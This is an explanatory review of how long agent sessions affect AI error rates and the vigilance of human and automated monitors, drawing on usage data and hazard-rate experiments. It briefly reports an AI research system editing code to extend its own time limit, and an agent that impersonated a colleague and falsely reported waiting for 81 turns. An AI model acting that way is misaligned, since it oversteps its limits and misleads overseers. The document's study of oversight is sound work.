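# Session length and the reliability of AI models and their human monitors

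## What a long session is and how its reliability is measured

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, often while a person supervises. An agent might read a file, run a command, look at the output and pick its next action. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move a large codebase to a new database and supervises it for an eight-hour working day. The agent proposes several hundred actions, and the engineer reads and approves them one at a time. By late afternoon the agent is working from a long record of its own earlier steps, and it may make more mistakes per step than it did in the morning. The engineer has spent hours approving requests that were nearly all harmless, and may miss a larger share of its mistakes. To test whether either decline happens, researchers first have to define "long" and decide what counts as getting worse.

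The terms are still loosely defined. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The model runs inside a harness, the software that executes its commands, returns the results and retries after a failure. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does.

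A session is one continuous run of work by a model on a task or conversation, together with the history that builds up. One session can include several small tasks, and one attempt at a large task can span several sessions if the harness saves its state. The context is the text that the model can read when it produces its next step: instructions, history, files and the results of earlier commands. A model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. When a session approaches this limit, the harness performs compaction, replacing the history with a shorter summary from which the work continues.

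### Three clocks

A session's length can be measured by the number of steps the agent has taken, the amount of text in its context, or the hours a person has been watching. These measures can easily diverge. A single command can add fifty pages of output to the context but only one step to the count. Compaction reduces the amount of text without changing the step count. If a new engineer takes over at noon, only the watching time resets to zero.

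In their survey, Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction for AI systems. A task has a long horizon if it requires many steps, a model has a long context if it can attend to a lot of text at once, and a system has long-term memory if information persists across steps or sessions. Each can occur without the others, and Chen and colleagues criticize researchers for using the terms almost interchangeably.

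A session can last much longer than the time the model spends working. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes one developer's overnight run, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built eleven features of a phone app. The run lasted 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time, a little under four hours. The agent that did the timing estimated that it had put about a tenth of the time in the wrong category. A managing session started a new agent for every feature, so each agent that wrote code began with a fresh context even though the overall run was very long.

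Parallel work produces the opposite mismatch, because a person supervising five agents can cover five hours of agent work in one hour of watching. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work running in an average day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point, whereas roughly two thirds of users elsewhere never ran two at once.

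Human working time is another measure, and it often causes confusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that this figure describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs. The same caution applies to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated those hours from transcripts, and OpenAI treats the estimates as directional.

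### How long sessions are in practice

Most agent work is done in short turns. A turn is one prompt from the user and everything the agent does in response until it stops. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because this length did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed to the rise.

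*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger and newer dataset of 13.5 million whole sessions with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from the first week of June 2026.

| GitHub Copilot, June 2026 | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session duration (minutes) | 4.2 | 39.5 | 177.8 | 62.6 |
| User turns per session | 3 | 7 | 15 | 6.1 |
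| Model calls per session | 15 | 42.8 | 100.5 | 40.6 |
| Tool calls per session | 13 | 45.6 | 111.4 | 43.6 |
| Turn duration (seconds) | 63.4 | 163.0 | 392.1 | 396.3 |

Half of all sessions end within about four minutes, but one in ten lasts roughly three hours or more. In sessions with more than one turn, the gaps between the end of one turn and the user's next message took up a median of 80% of the elapsed time. The telemetry does not record whether users spent those gaps reading the agent's work closely or doing something else.

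Measured in tokens, even ordinary sessions are long. The median model call in the Copilot data had a prompt of 68,000 tokens, and on average about three quarters of a prompt was conversation history and tool messages. Compaction occurred in only 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions used 44% of all tokens. A typical compaction removed 73% of the prompt, and the most extreme sessions were compacted forty times. The results of a study of very long sessions therefore depend largely on what the compaction summaries keep.

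Claude Code sessions follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, found about four turns in a typical session and around ten actions per prompt, sometimes over a hundred. The eight-hour session with one attentive engineer is thus unusual, though less so than these numbers suggest, because they cover only interactive use and Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. Companies also advertise much longer runs. Amazon wrote in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 can work for days at a time, and Anthropic wrote that the model stays focused across millions of tokens. These claims describe how long a model can keep working, but judging its reliability would require knowing how often it fails in the first hour and in the tenth.

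### Accumulation and degradation

Longer sessions go wrong more often even if nothing deteriorates. Suppose that every step carries a 1% risk of a failure that ruins the task, independently of the other steps. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Step 100 is as safe as step 1, but the session has had more opportunities to fail, an effect called accumulation. With the same invented 1% risk on each model call, 86% of Copilot sessions of median length would finish without such a failure, compared with 37% of sessions at the 90th percentile of length.

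Degradation means that the risk per step itself goes up as the session continues. The quantity that separates the two is the hazard rate, the chance of a first failure in the next step (or minute) given that none has happened so far. If *h*ₖ is the hazard rate at step *k*, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

Under pure accumulation every *h* is the same. Under degradation the later ones are larger.

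A success rate for whole sessions cannot distinguish the two cases. An agent whose hazard rate climbs steadily from 0.5% at the first step to 1.5% at the hundredth finishes 37% of its runs, the same as the agent with a constant 1% rate. The two differ in when they fail. The steady agent gets through the first fifty steps 61% of the time and, having done so, gets through the next fifty 61% of the time as well. For the deteriorating agent, the figures are 69% and 53%. This matters in practice because a fresh start halfway through would not change the steady agent's hazard rate but might bring the deteriorating agent's back down.

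The hazard rate is hard to estimate from logs of real work, and the estimate can be biased in either direction. If half of all sessions involve easy tasks with a hazard rate of 0.2% and half involve hard tasks with a rate of 2%, the average starts at 1.1%. After 100 steps, most of the hard sessions have failed, and the average among the remaining sessions is about 0.45%. Agents would seem to become more reliable over time, even though the hazard rate hadn't fallen in any session. Errors can also make sessions longer, in which case long sessions will contain more errors than short ones. Liu and colleagues found that about 9% of turns involved repeated tool failures and retries. These turns had a median of 36 model calls, compared with between four and five for all turns. An experiment that holds the task fixed and changes only what came before it gives much better evidence than a comparison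 of long and short sessions from real work.

The retries also make it unclear what counts as an error. If a build fails and the agent notices and repairs it two steps later, the failure could be counted as an error or as ordinary work. A hazard rate therefore means little unless the researcher specifies which failures it includes.

### Who checks the work, and what gets past them

An error does harm only if nobody stops it in time. A monitor is whoever checks the agent's work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe three forms of oversight, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory: steering, in which users set the task, limits and permissions beforehand; real-time monitoring; and auditing afterward.

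The engineer in the opening example approves each action, which is the most demanding kind of real-time monitoring. It gives the person a chance to stop a harmful command before it runs, but requires a constant stream of small decisions. Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks on its public API and in 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

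When a person watches live, the agent proceeds without asking, and the person interrupts if something looks wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt more often than beginners. The agent may also stop to ask a question. With review afterwards, the person checks the work only once the run is over. This suits overnight work, where the engineer finds a finished change in the morning, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a database, and the reviewer may not notice that a correct-looking result was reached by a bad method. Passi and Singh cite an automated research system from the company Sakana AI that tried to edit the code to extend the time limit when its experiments ran past it.

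In August 2026, Anthropic replaced user approval of each action in Claude Code with an automated monitor as the default on most of its subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The monitor is a classifier that examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

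The central measure for any of these monitors is the miss rate, the share of real errors that they fail to catch. It can't be calculated from the approval rate alone. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which means they refuse thirty in a thousand. If ten of those thousand prompts are dangerous, the thirty refusals could include all ten or none of them. To measure the miss rate, researchers need to know how many errors there are and where, so they usually plant them. They also need to count false alarms, because a monitor who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well a person tells good from bad and how readily they object.

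The hazard rate and the miss rate together determine how many errors reach the finished work. The agent in the earlier example has a 1% risk of error at each step. If its monitor catches half of the errors and a caught error does no damage, 0.5% of steps let a failure through and 61% of hundred-step sessions end well. If the miss rate rises from 50% to 90% and the agent doesn't change, only 40% end well. This calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss any error, which is optimistic, since the mistakes that look most like normal work are presumably the hardest to spot.

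### Hours and months

People can also become worse monitors over a much longer period. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight depends on, such as critical thinking and domain knowledge. They build on the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared when they need to step in. They also discuss approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

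Skill loss and fatigue call for different evidence and different remedies. An engineer may overlook a faulty database migration even when fully rested if they have not written database code for a year, and a skilled engineer may overlook it after three hundred approvals. Comparing the same person's first hour of work across many months would help detect skill loss, while a decline within a session would show up in a comparison of the first and last hours of the same day. The two may well combine, since a task that has become unfamiliar is probably more tiring to check. This section is about the decline within a session, which a break or a change of shift might repair.

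## Four views of what session length does

Whether a break or a change of shift would help depends on what goes wrong as a session gets longer, and people who study AI agents give four broad answers. Some think the agent and its monitor both get worse. Others think that long sessions simply leave more chances for error, that requests, rather than hours, wear people down, or that nobody should be watching continuously. Many of the authors below would probably accept parts of several answers, and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society co-wrote a main text for two of them. But the answers imply different results for the same experiments.

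### Both sides get worse

Mitchell and colleagues sum up the human half of this view in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that to judge a request properly, a monitor must keep in mind the agent's goal, its current plan, what it has already done and what the requested action might cause. That takes effort, so when requests look routine, people fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that code which passes its tests is correct. Mitchell and colleagues add that people do not easily switch back to slow, deliberate reasoning in the middle of a task. An engineer who has spent an hour approving harmless commands is badly prepared to catch one that would delete a database.

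They also describe a loop that runs through training. Developers often train and evaluate models on signals such as user approval. A tired overseer may approve any plan that sounds fluent, and if the developer counts this as success, later models will tend to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which get even less scrutiny. Because this loop requires retraining, it can't explain why performance drops between morning and afternoon of the same day. A faster loop is conceivable, in which an agent's output becomes easier to skim as its user tires within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues propose a way to look for this but do not report finding it.

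Much of their evidence concerns months of use rather than hours. They cite, for example, research on skill loss among endoscopists who had worked with AI and on weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They say less about single sessions, mainly discussing approval fatigue and recommending enforced breaks, rotations and shifts. They cite a study of vigilance to support breaks and the US rest rules for airline crews to support shifts, but neither involved AI agents. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while the user of an agent has to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding.

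Research on long agent runs suggests that a long history is itself a hazard, because later steps build on any errors it contains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a false assumption can enter with a retrieved statement, stay in the agent's memory, pass to another agent and finally become a change to an outside system. In one published run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

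Nobody seems to have stated the whole thesis in print. Mitchell and colleagues do not argue that models get worse as a session lengthens, and Wang and colleagues studied the logs of agents, not the behaviour of people watching them. Combining the two gives a modest or a strong claim. In the modest version, the agent and its monitor decline separately, and the effects multiply. If the agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2% per step while the monitor's miss rate doubles from 25% to 50%, the share of steps that let an error through rises fourfold, from 0.25% to 1%. In the strong version, each decline also worsens the other: errors that the monitor misses stay in the context and lead to more errors, which make the work more tiring to check. If so, the agent should start to make fewer errors when a rested monitor takes over at hour six.

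On this view, an agent should also follow its rules less reliably as a session goes on. Chen and colleagues list eroding constraints as one of the failures of long runs. If an engineer tells an agent at the start to leave the production database alone, the agent should be more likely to break that rule at step 400 than at step 40.

### Length only adds up risk

A language model does not tire as a person does, because the same fixed network computes step 4 and step 400. Only the text it reads changes. If the harness keeps that text short and accurate, there is no obvious reason for step 400 to be riskier than step 4. A constant risk at each step is enough to explain why so many long sessions fail, since a longer session has more steps at which it can fail.

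If every step carries a 1% risk of ruinous failure, half of all sessions get through 69 steps without one, a quarter get through 138 and an eighth get through 207. The same reasoning applies to the monitor. Someone who misses a quarter of errors every hour will miss about eight times as many in an eight-hour watch as in a one-hour watch, even if their attention never declines.

Retries make failing sessions longer, and Wang and colleagues give another reason to be careful about blaming length for failures. They used Anthropic's Claude to annotate 95 failed runs and found that the fault behind the failure typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and that the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two thirds of the run. An agent that visibly fails late in a run may therefore have made its decisive mistake near the beginning.

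That is some evidence against the idea that models wear out. But Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs and recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure, so their figures can't show whether the hazard rate rises. We would also expect an early fault to lead to later ones if errors in the history contaminate the steps that follow.

If long sessions fail more often only because errors accumulate, splitting a 300-step job into three fresh sessions would leave the chance of failure at about 95%, unless someone checked the work between sessions. A break would not lower the monitor's miss rate either. The agent would break its safety rules more often in a long session only because it had more chances to. The surest remedy is to lower the error rate per step, which must fall to about a tenth to keep the same odds over ten times as many steps.

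### Requests wear people down, not hours

Approval fatigue need not depend on how long a session lasts. In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identified it as a core vulnerability and attributed it to people getting used to confirmation prompts. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to exploit people's trust with harmless-looking summaries.

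Part of the trouble is the volume of actions that people have to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review and review eventually becomes a reflex. This can happen unnoticed long before anything fails. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer whose reliability falls with the number of requests, not with time, though Turan assumed this decline rather than measuring it in people.

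Rare errors would be a problem even for a monitor who never tired. Suppose that a share *p* of requests is dangerous and the monitor wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. The best policy is to object only when the evidence is at least

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one. If the two mistakes cost the same and one request in ten is dangerous, the threshold is 9. If one in a hundred is dangerous, it is 99, and the monitor will sensibly let through many requests that look somewhat suspicious. Signal detection theory calls this threshold the response criterion. It is separate from sensitivity, the ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, which may not have changed at all. High stakes push the other way: if a miss costs fifty times as much as a false alarm, the threshold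 falls from 99 to about 2.

Trust has a similar effect. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that people adjusted their oversight to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Checking less freed time for other things, so it was not always blind trust. But some accounts suggested that people could stop checking without noticing at the time.

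The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, points out that both too much work and too little can harm a monitor's performance. Reviewing a lot of AI output creates a "verification burden". Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. A radiologist who signs off one correct scan after another has the opposite problem, "vigilance atrophy", in which the monitor becomes passive because so little happens. The same person can suffer from both on the same day, and the remedies are almost opposite. Approving hundreds of commands that are nearly all harmless seems likely to cause both at once.

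If the number of requests makes monitors less careful, an engineer who handles 400 requests in four hours should miss a larger share of errors than one who handles 40 in the same time. Two engineers who each handle 200 requests, one in two hours and the other in six, should do about equally well. Monitors should also become more careful just after they see the agent fail. An agent that was visibly getting worse would therefore make its monitor more alert, which is the reverse of the spiral in which agent and monitor make each other worse. The most dangerous agent to supervise would be one that is almost always right. A lunch break would not help much, since someone who trusts the agent before the break will presumably still trust it afterward. Giving monitors fewer requests should help, as should planting known errors for them to find.

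### Watching is the wrong job

Anthropic defines effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and says that this does not require approving every action. Its evidence is how Claude Code users change with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from vetting each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. It therefore opposes rules requiring human approval of every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anything safer.

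Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in less friction. It also concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it. Still, there is a good case for rationing attention. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. An engineer who reviews only those eight in a thousand can think about each one. Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, and OpenAI designed its Operator agent to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. There may be no alternative for long unattended runs because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a person who is away cannot review each action before it happens.

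If there are fewer checks, each one has to be better, and Passi and Singh show how difficult that is for each of their three forms of oversight. Auditing a finished run can become a large task in itself. In one case, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Auditing only the result is quicker but can miss a bad method. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent that was supposed to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies used the speed of a single fly instead. Its answer passed the laboratory's test because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

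Live monitoring gives people the same large amount of information with less time to read it. Passi and Singh recommend showing them a few telling signs instead of everything. One researcher in the laboratory checks an analysis of walking flies by plotting the left and right front legs, which should swing in opposite phase. The plot can quickly show that the data are wrong, but it can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame. With steering, users don't have to watch the agent, but they must foresee what might go wrong. Sparse instructions leave the agent to guess, and exhaustive ones can take so much work that delegating is no longer worthwhile.

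These difficulties point to a weakness in Anthropic's position. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done, and Passi and Singh observe that companies often find it easier to add a confirmation prompt than to give a usable account of the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who rarely need to step in lose track of what the system is doing. A monitor who checks in twice a day may be rested but unprepared to intervene.

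If this view is right, using the same amount of human attention for a few planned checks instead of constant approval should catch more of the serious errors. The timing of the checks should matter more than the length of the session. If faults usually arise as early as they did in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, reviewing the plan a fifth of the way through could be more useful than a careful review at the end.

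### Where the views divide

Five questions separate the views, and experiments can address all of them.

| Question | Both sides get worse | Length only adds up risk | Requests wear people down | Watching is the wrong job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model make more errors per step? | Yes, as errors build up in its history | No, the rate stays constant | No firm prediction | No firm prediction; a rise would call for earlier checks |
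| Do safety rules weaken? | Yes, they lose their hold as the session grows | No, but a longer session tests them more often | No firm prediction | Perhaps; permissions set beforehand should limit the harm |
| Does human detection fall? | Yes, with time on watch | No, the miss rate stays constant | Yes, with more requests, rarer errors and growing trust | Yes under constant watching, less so at planned checks |
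| Do the two sides affect each other? | Yes, each decline worsens the other | No | Yes, but a reliable agent makes a careless monitor and visible failures make a careful one | Only weakly, if checks come before errors spread |
| What should help? | Fresh sessions for the agent; breaks and shifts for people | Lower error rates and checks that catch errors | Fewer requests and planted errors | Limits set in advance and checks before irreversible actions |

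## Does a model make more errors per step as a session grows?

Experiments on small language models show that the risk of an error at each step can rise as a session gets longer. It is still unknown whether this happens in the best current agents, because most published figures compare short tasks with long ones that also differ in other ways. The debate over how to interpret these figures began with a simple mathematical model in which the risk of an error is the same at every step.

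### A half-life for agents

METR's data show how often agents finish tasks that would take a person a given time, and the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained the fall by supposing that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

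2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord compares *h* to the half-life of a radioactive atom, because every further stretch of length *h* halves the chance of success.

The formula also predicts the length of task an agent can complete at other levels of reliability. The agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as *h*, 90% of the time at a seventh of *h*, and 99% of the time at a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The second figure is about a quarter of the first, not a third, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

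Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task, so longer tasks fail more often only because they contain more chances to fail. His rationale was that a long task consists of many subtasks, all of which an agent must get right, which would also mean that agents seldom recover from their mistakes. People did not fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant risk, their success rate would be about 6% at twelve hours, but METR's figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier errors, or that the curve might be an artefact of averaging people of different ability.

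Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve from survival analysis. In the notation above, it gives a success rate of

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*).

If *κ* is 1, the risk stays constant as the task goes on, as in Ord's model. The risk falls if *κ* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

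This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The change raises predicted success on tasks longer than *h* and lowers it on shorter ones. With a *κ* of 0.6, an agent would complete 35% of tasks twice as long as *h*, compared with 25% under constant risk. But it would complete only 84% of tasks a tenth as long as *h*, compared with 93%, and the length it could manage with 99% reliability would fall from a seventieth of *h* to less than a thousandth.

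If Ord's new reading were right, an agent that had worked for a few hours without failing would be less likely to fail next than one that had just started, and both views that blame session length would be wrong. Hamilton was more cautious. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's own curve for seven models and worse for seven others, and Hamilton warned that task length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

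### What a curve drawn across tasks can't show

That warning undermines the whole inference. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. The success rates at one hour and eight hours come from different sets of tasks.

Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. An agent has a half-life of eight hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones, and its risk of failure is constant within each task.

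| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Prediction if one constant risk applied to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 6% |

The hard tasks fail first, as they do in logs of real work, so the average falls more slowly than it would under a single constant risk. A Weibull curve fitted to the average would have a *κ* below 1. Ord described this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

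Zhao shows that the curve would look exactly the same whether the risk within each task was falling, constant or rising steeply. If a task's difficulty multiplies its risk by some factor, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, then a fitted *κ* of 0.6 is only a lower limit on the true *κ* within tasks. In one simulation with a constant risk within every task, Zhao's fit returned a *κ* of 0.53, lower than the values that had changed Ord's mind.

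Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information about whether the risk of failure rises during a task. If the risk is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a two-hour task of the same difficulty, because both involve two hours at the same risk. If the risk rises, success in both short attempts should be more likely than success in the long one, because the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first.

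Zhao applied this comparison to two public releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. Some of the strongest models showed rising risk. When Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, so that a shared technical fault could not make them agree, risk rose for all five strong models in the earlier release and three of five in the later one. But this result is fragile, because none of the ten strong models in the later release showed a clear rise when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

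The comparison also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. This could easily be false, since an agent may have trouble with a large codebase from the first minute. Data that record only whether an agent finished usually can't show whether the assumption holds, so Zhao tested it directly.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao's test used a chain of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. It had to multiply the digit by the first number in one list, add the first number in the other, repeat this on the result with each following pair, and report every result along the way. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, so the model faced the same first 24 steps in both. Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight attempts per problem at each length, and registered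 the main analyses in advance.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of attempts at the short version (697 of 800) and 72% of attempts at the long one (573 of 800). In the next two experiments, which used the same model, the gap was between 9.5 and 14 percentage points. The fourth experiment tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in versions with 48 and 96 steps. Accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer version.

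At least for Qwen3-8B on its recommended settings, making the problem longer raised the failure rate mainly in the later steps that the short and long versions shared. Length made no difference on the first six steps. On steps 19 to 24, the model failed 1.8% of the time when the problem ended at step 24 and 13.4% of the time when it continued to step 48.

To find out why, Zhao gave the model the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 results. With Qwen3-8B, most of the harm remained. The longer lists, which added only 144 tokens, lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more results lowered it by 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The rest of the difference came from an extra sentence in the prompt, which, if anything, helped. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop. Asking for more steps also lowered accuracy, partly because the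 model sometimes returned no readable answer to the longest problems.

By step 20 the model had done the same amount of work in both versions, but it made more mistakes when its context contained more material. This effect is different from an agent getting worse over a day of work. If agents behave the same way, one that starts with a plan covering 300 files may make more errors on the first twenty than one whose plan covers only those twenty.

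Zhao also found evidence that the risk of error rises within a run. If the risk stayed level or fell, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, the actual chance was 50 to 63 percentage points below this minimum, depending on the experiment. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 13 points below over 96 steps. So for at least some problems, the risk was higher in the second half of the run than in the first. This result doesn't depend on comparing tasks of different lengths, and it counts only first errors, so earlier mistakes can't explain it.

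The cause is less certain. Finding the fortieth number in a list may be harder than finding the fourth, and Zhao's design could not separate this from the effect of a longer chain of written reasoning. When Zhao posed steps 25 to 48 as a new problem with the correct starting value, the error rate returned to roughly its short-problem level. This may be evidence that restarting an agent helps, but both models are small and neither used tools.

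### Step count against context length

Before these experiments, researchers mostly blamed the amount of text. *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long input. In 2025 the company Chroma published *Context Rot*, a report on how performance changes as the input grows, and people now use the phrase for almost any decline in a long session. These studies showed that a model can accept a long text without using all of it well, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

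Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the steps. Nine models made 10,664 runs of up to 32 steps on four invented tasks: updating account balances, tracking a variable through a series of assignments, editing a short string, and following a hidden chain of links by making tool calls. In the longer runs, the models got 58% of steps right in the first third of the run and 44% in the last third.

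Mittal interprets this decline as a rising risk of error per step, but it could also come from errors carrying forward. Once an agent in these tasks has the wrong balance or the wrong string, its later answers will usually be wrong too. If an agent had a constant 3% chance per step of making its first mistake and never recovered, its accuracy in a 30-step run would average 85% over the first ten steps and 46% over the last ten. That decline is larger than the one Mittal measured, even though the risk per step stays constant.

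The tool-calling task gives better evidence. Seven of the nine models solved every two-link chain, but none solved more than a third of the sixteen-link chains. Qwen2.5-72B solved 87% of eight-link chains. If its risk of error per link were constant, it would have solved about 75% of sixteen-link chains, but it solved 13%. Each figure seems to come from only about fifteen runs, though small samples alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

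The larger problem is that even the strongest models tested are far behind current systems. The models include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of Llama with 1.2 billion parameters. A chain of sixteen tool calls is also close to the median length of an ordinary Copilot session in June 2026, so a current agent that failed as often as these models did would hardly be usable.

Mittal also projects success rates for real work, but these projections do not follow from the stated formula. Mittal reports that agents with an average success rate of 0.61 per step should complete 42% of eight-step tasks and 24% of hundred-step tasks. The formula gives about 2% for eight steps (0.61^8) and practically zero for a hundred. Averaging separate projections for strong and weak models could produce numbers like Mittal's, much as the mixture of easy and hard tasks did above, but 0.61 would then not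 describe any particular agent.

To test the effect of context, Mittal gave models the same operations in three formats. In the first, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. Each doubling in the number of steps cut the odds of success by 36%. In the second, the turns were the same but the model saw a shortened history and a record of the current state, and each doubling cut the odds by 50%. In the third, the model received all the instructions in a single prompt, and the decline was about the same as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that shortening the context makes it worse.

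The first half of that conclusion is reasonable for runs of this size, where the whole history was presumably only a few thousand tokens long, but these runs provide little evidence about an agent with a history of 500,000 tokens. The second half may depend on how the history was shortened, because a model that loses information it needs will do worse even with a small context.

*You don't need long context* (November 2026) reports nearly the opposite result with stronger models. Frontier models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when the harness compacted the history often. On long software tasks, performance did not collapse even when the model took at most one action in each context. Presumably these summaries kept what mattered and Mittal's did not, or the newer models could make better use of them. If long histories seriously hurt accuracy on these tasks, we might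 expect shorter ones to raise it noticeably, but the paper's main claim is only that they do not lower it much. Its case for shorter histories rests on cost, since generating a token late in a long context can cost up to seven times as much as generating one early.

Another way to isolate the effect of length is to add text unrelated to the task. In a small experiment in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), gpt-oss-20b solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of ordinary prose without digits, presented as material from earlier in the session. Its arithmetic error rate varied by no more than four percentage points across all lengths.

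Zhao used the same model and found that longer lists of numbers lowered its accuracy by 17 points. Tens of thousands of tokens of irrelevant prose did little harm, whereas a short list of extra numbers that the model could confuse with the right ones did a lot. The problems and settings were not identical, but the contrast suggests that the content of the text matters more than its length. The history of a real coding session is probably more like the lists, because it may contain four versions of the same file, several similar error messages and two plans that the agent has abandoned.

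### Longer tasks and larger environments

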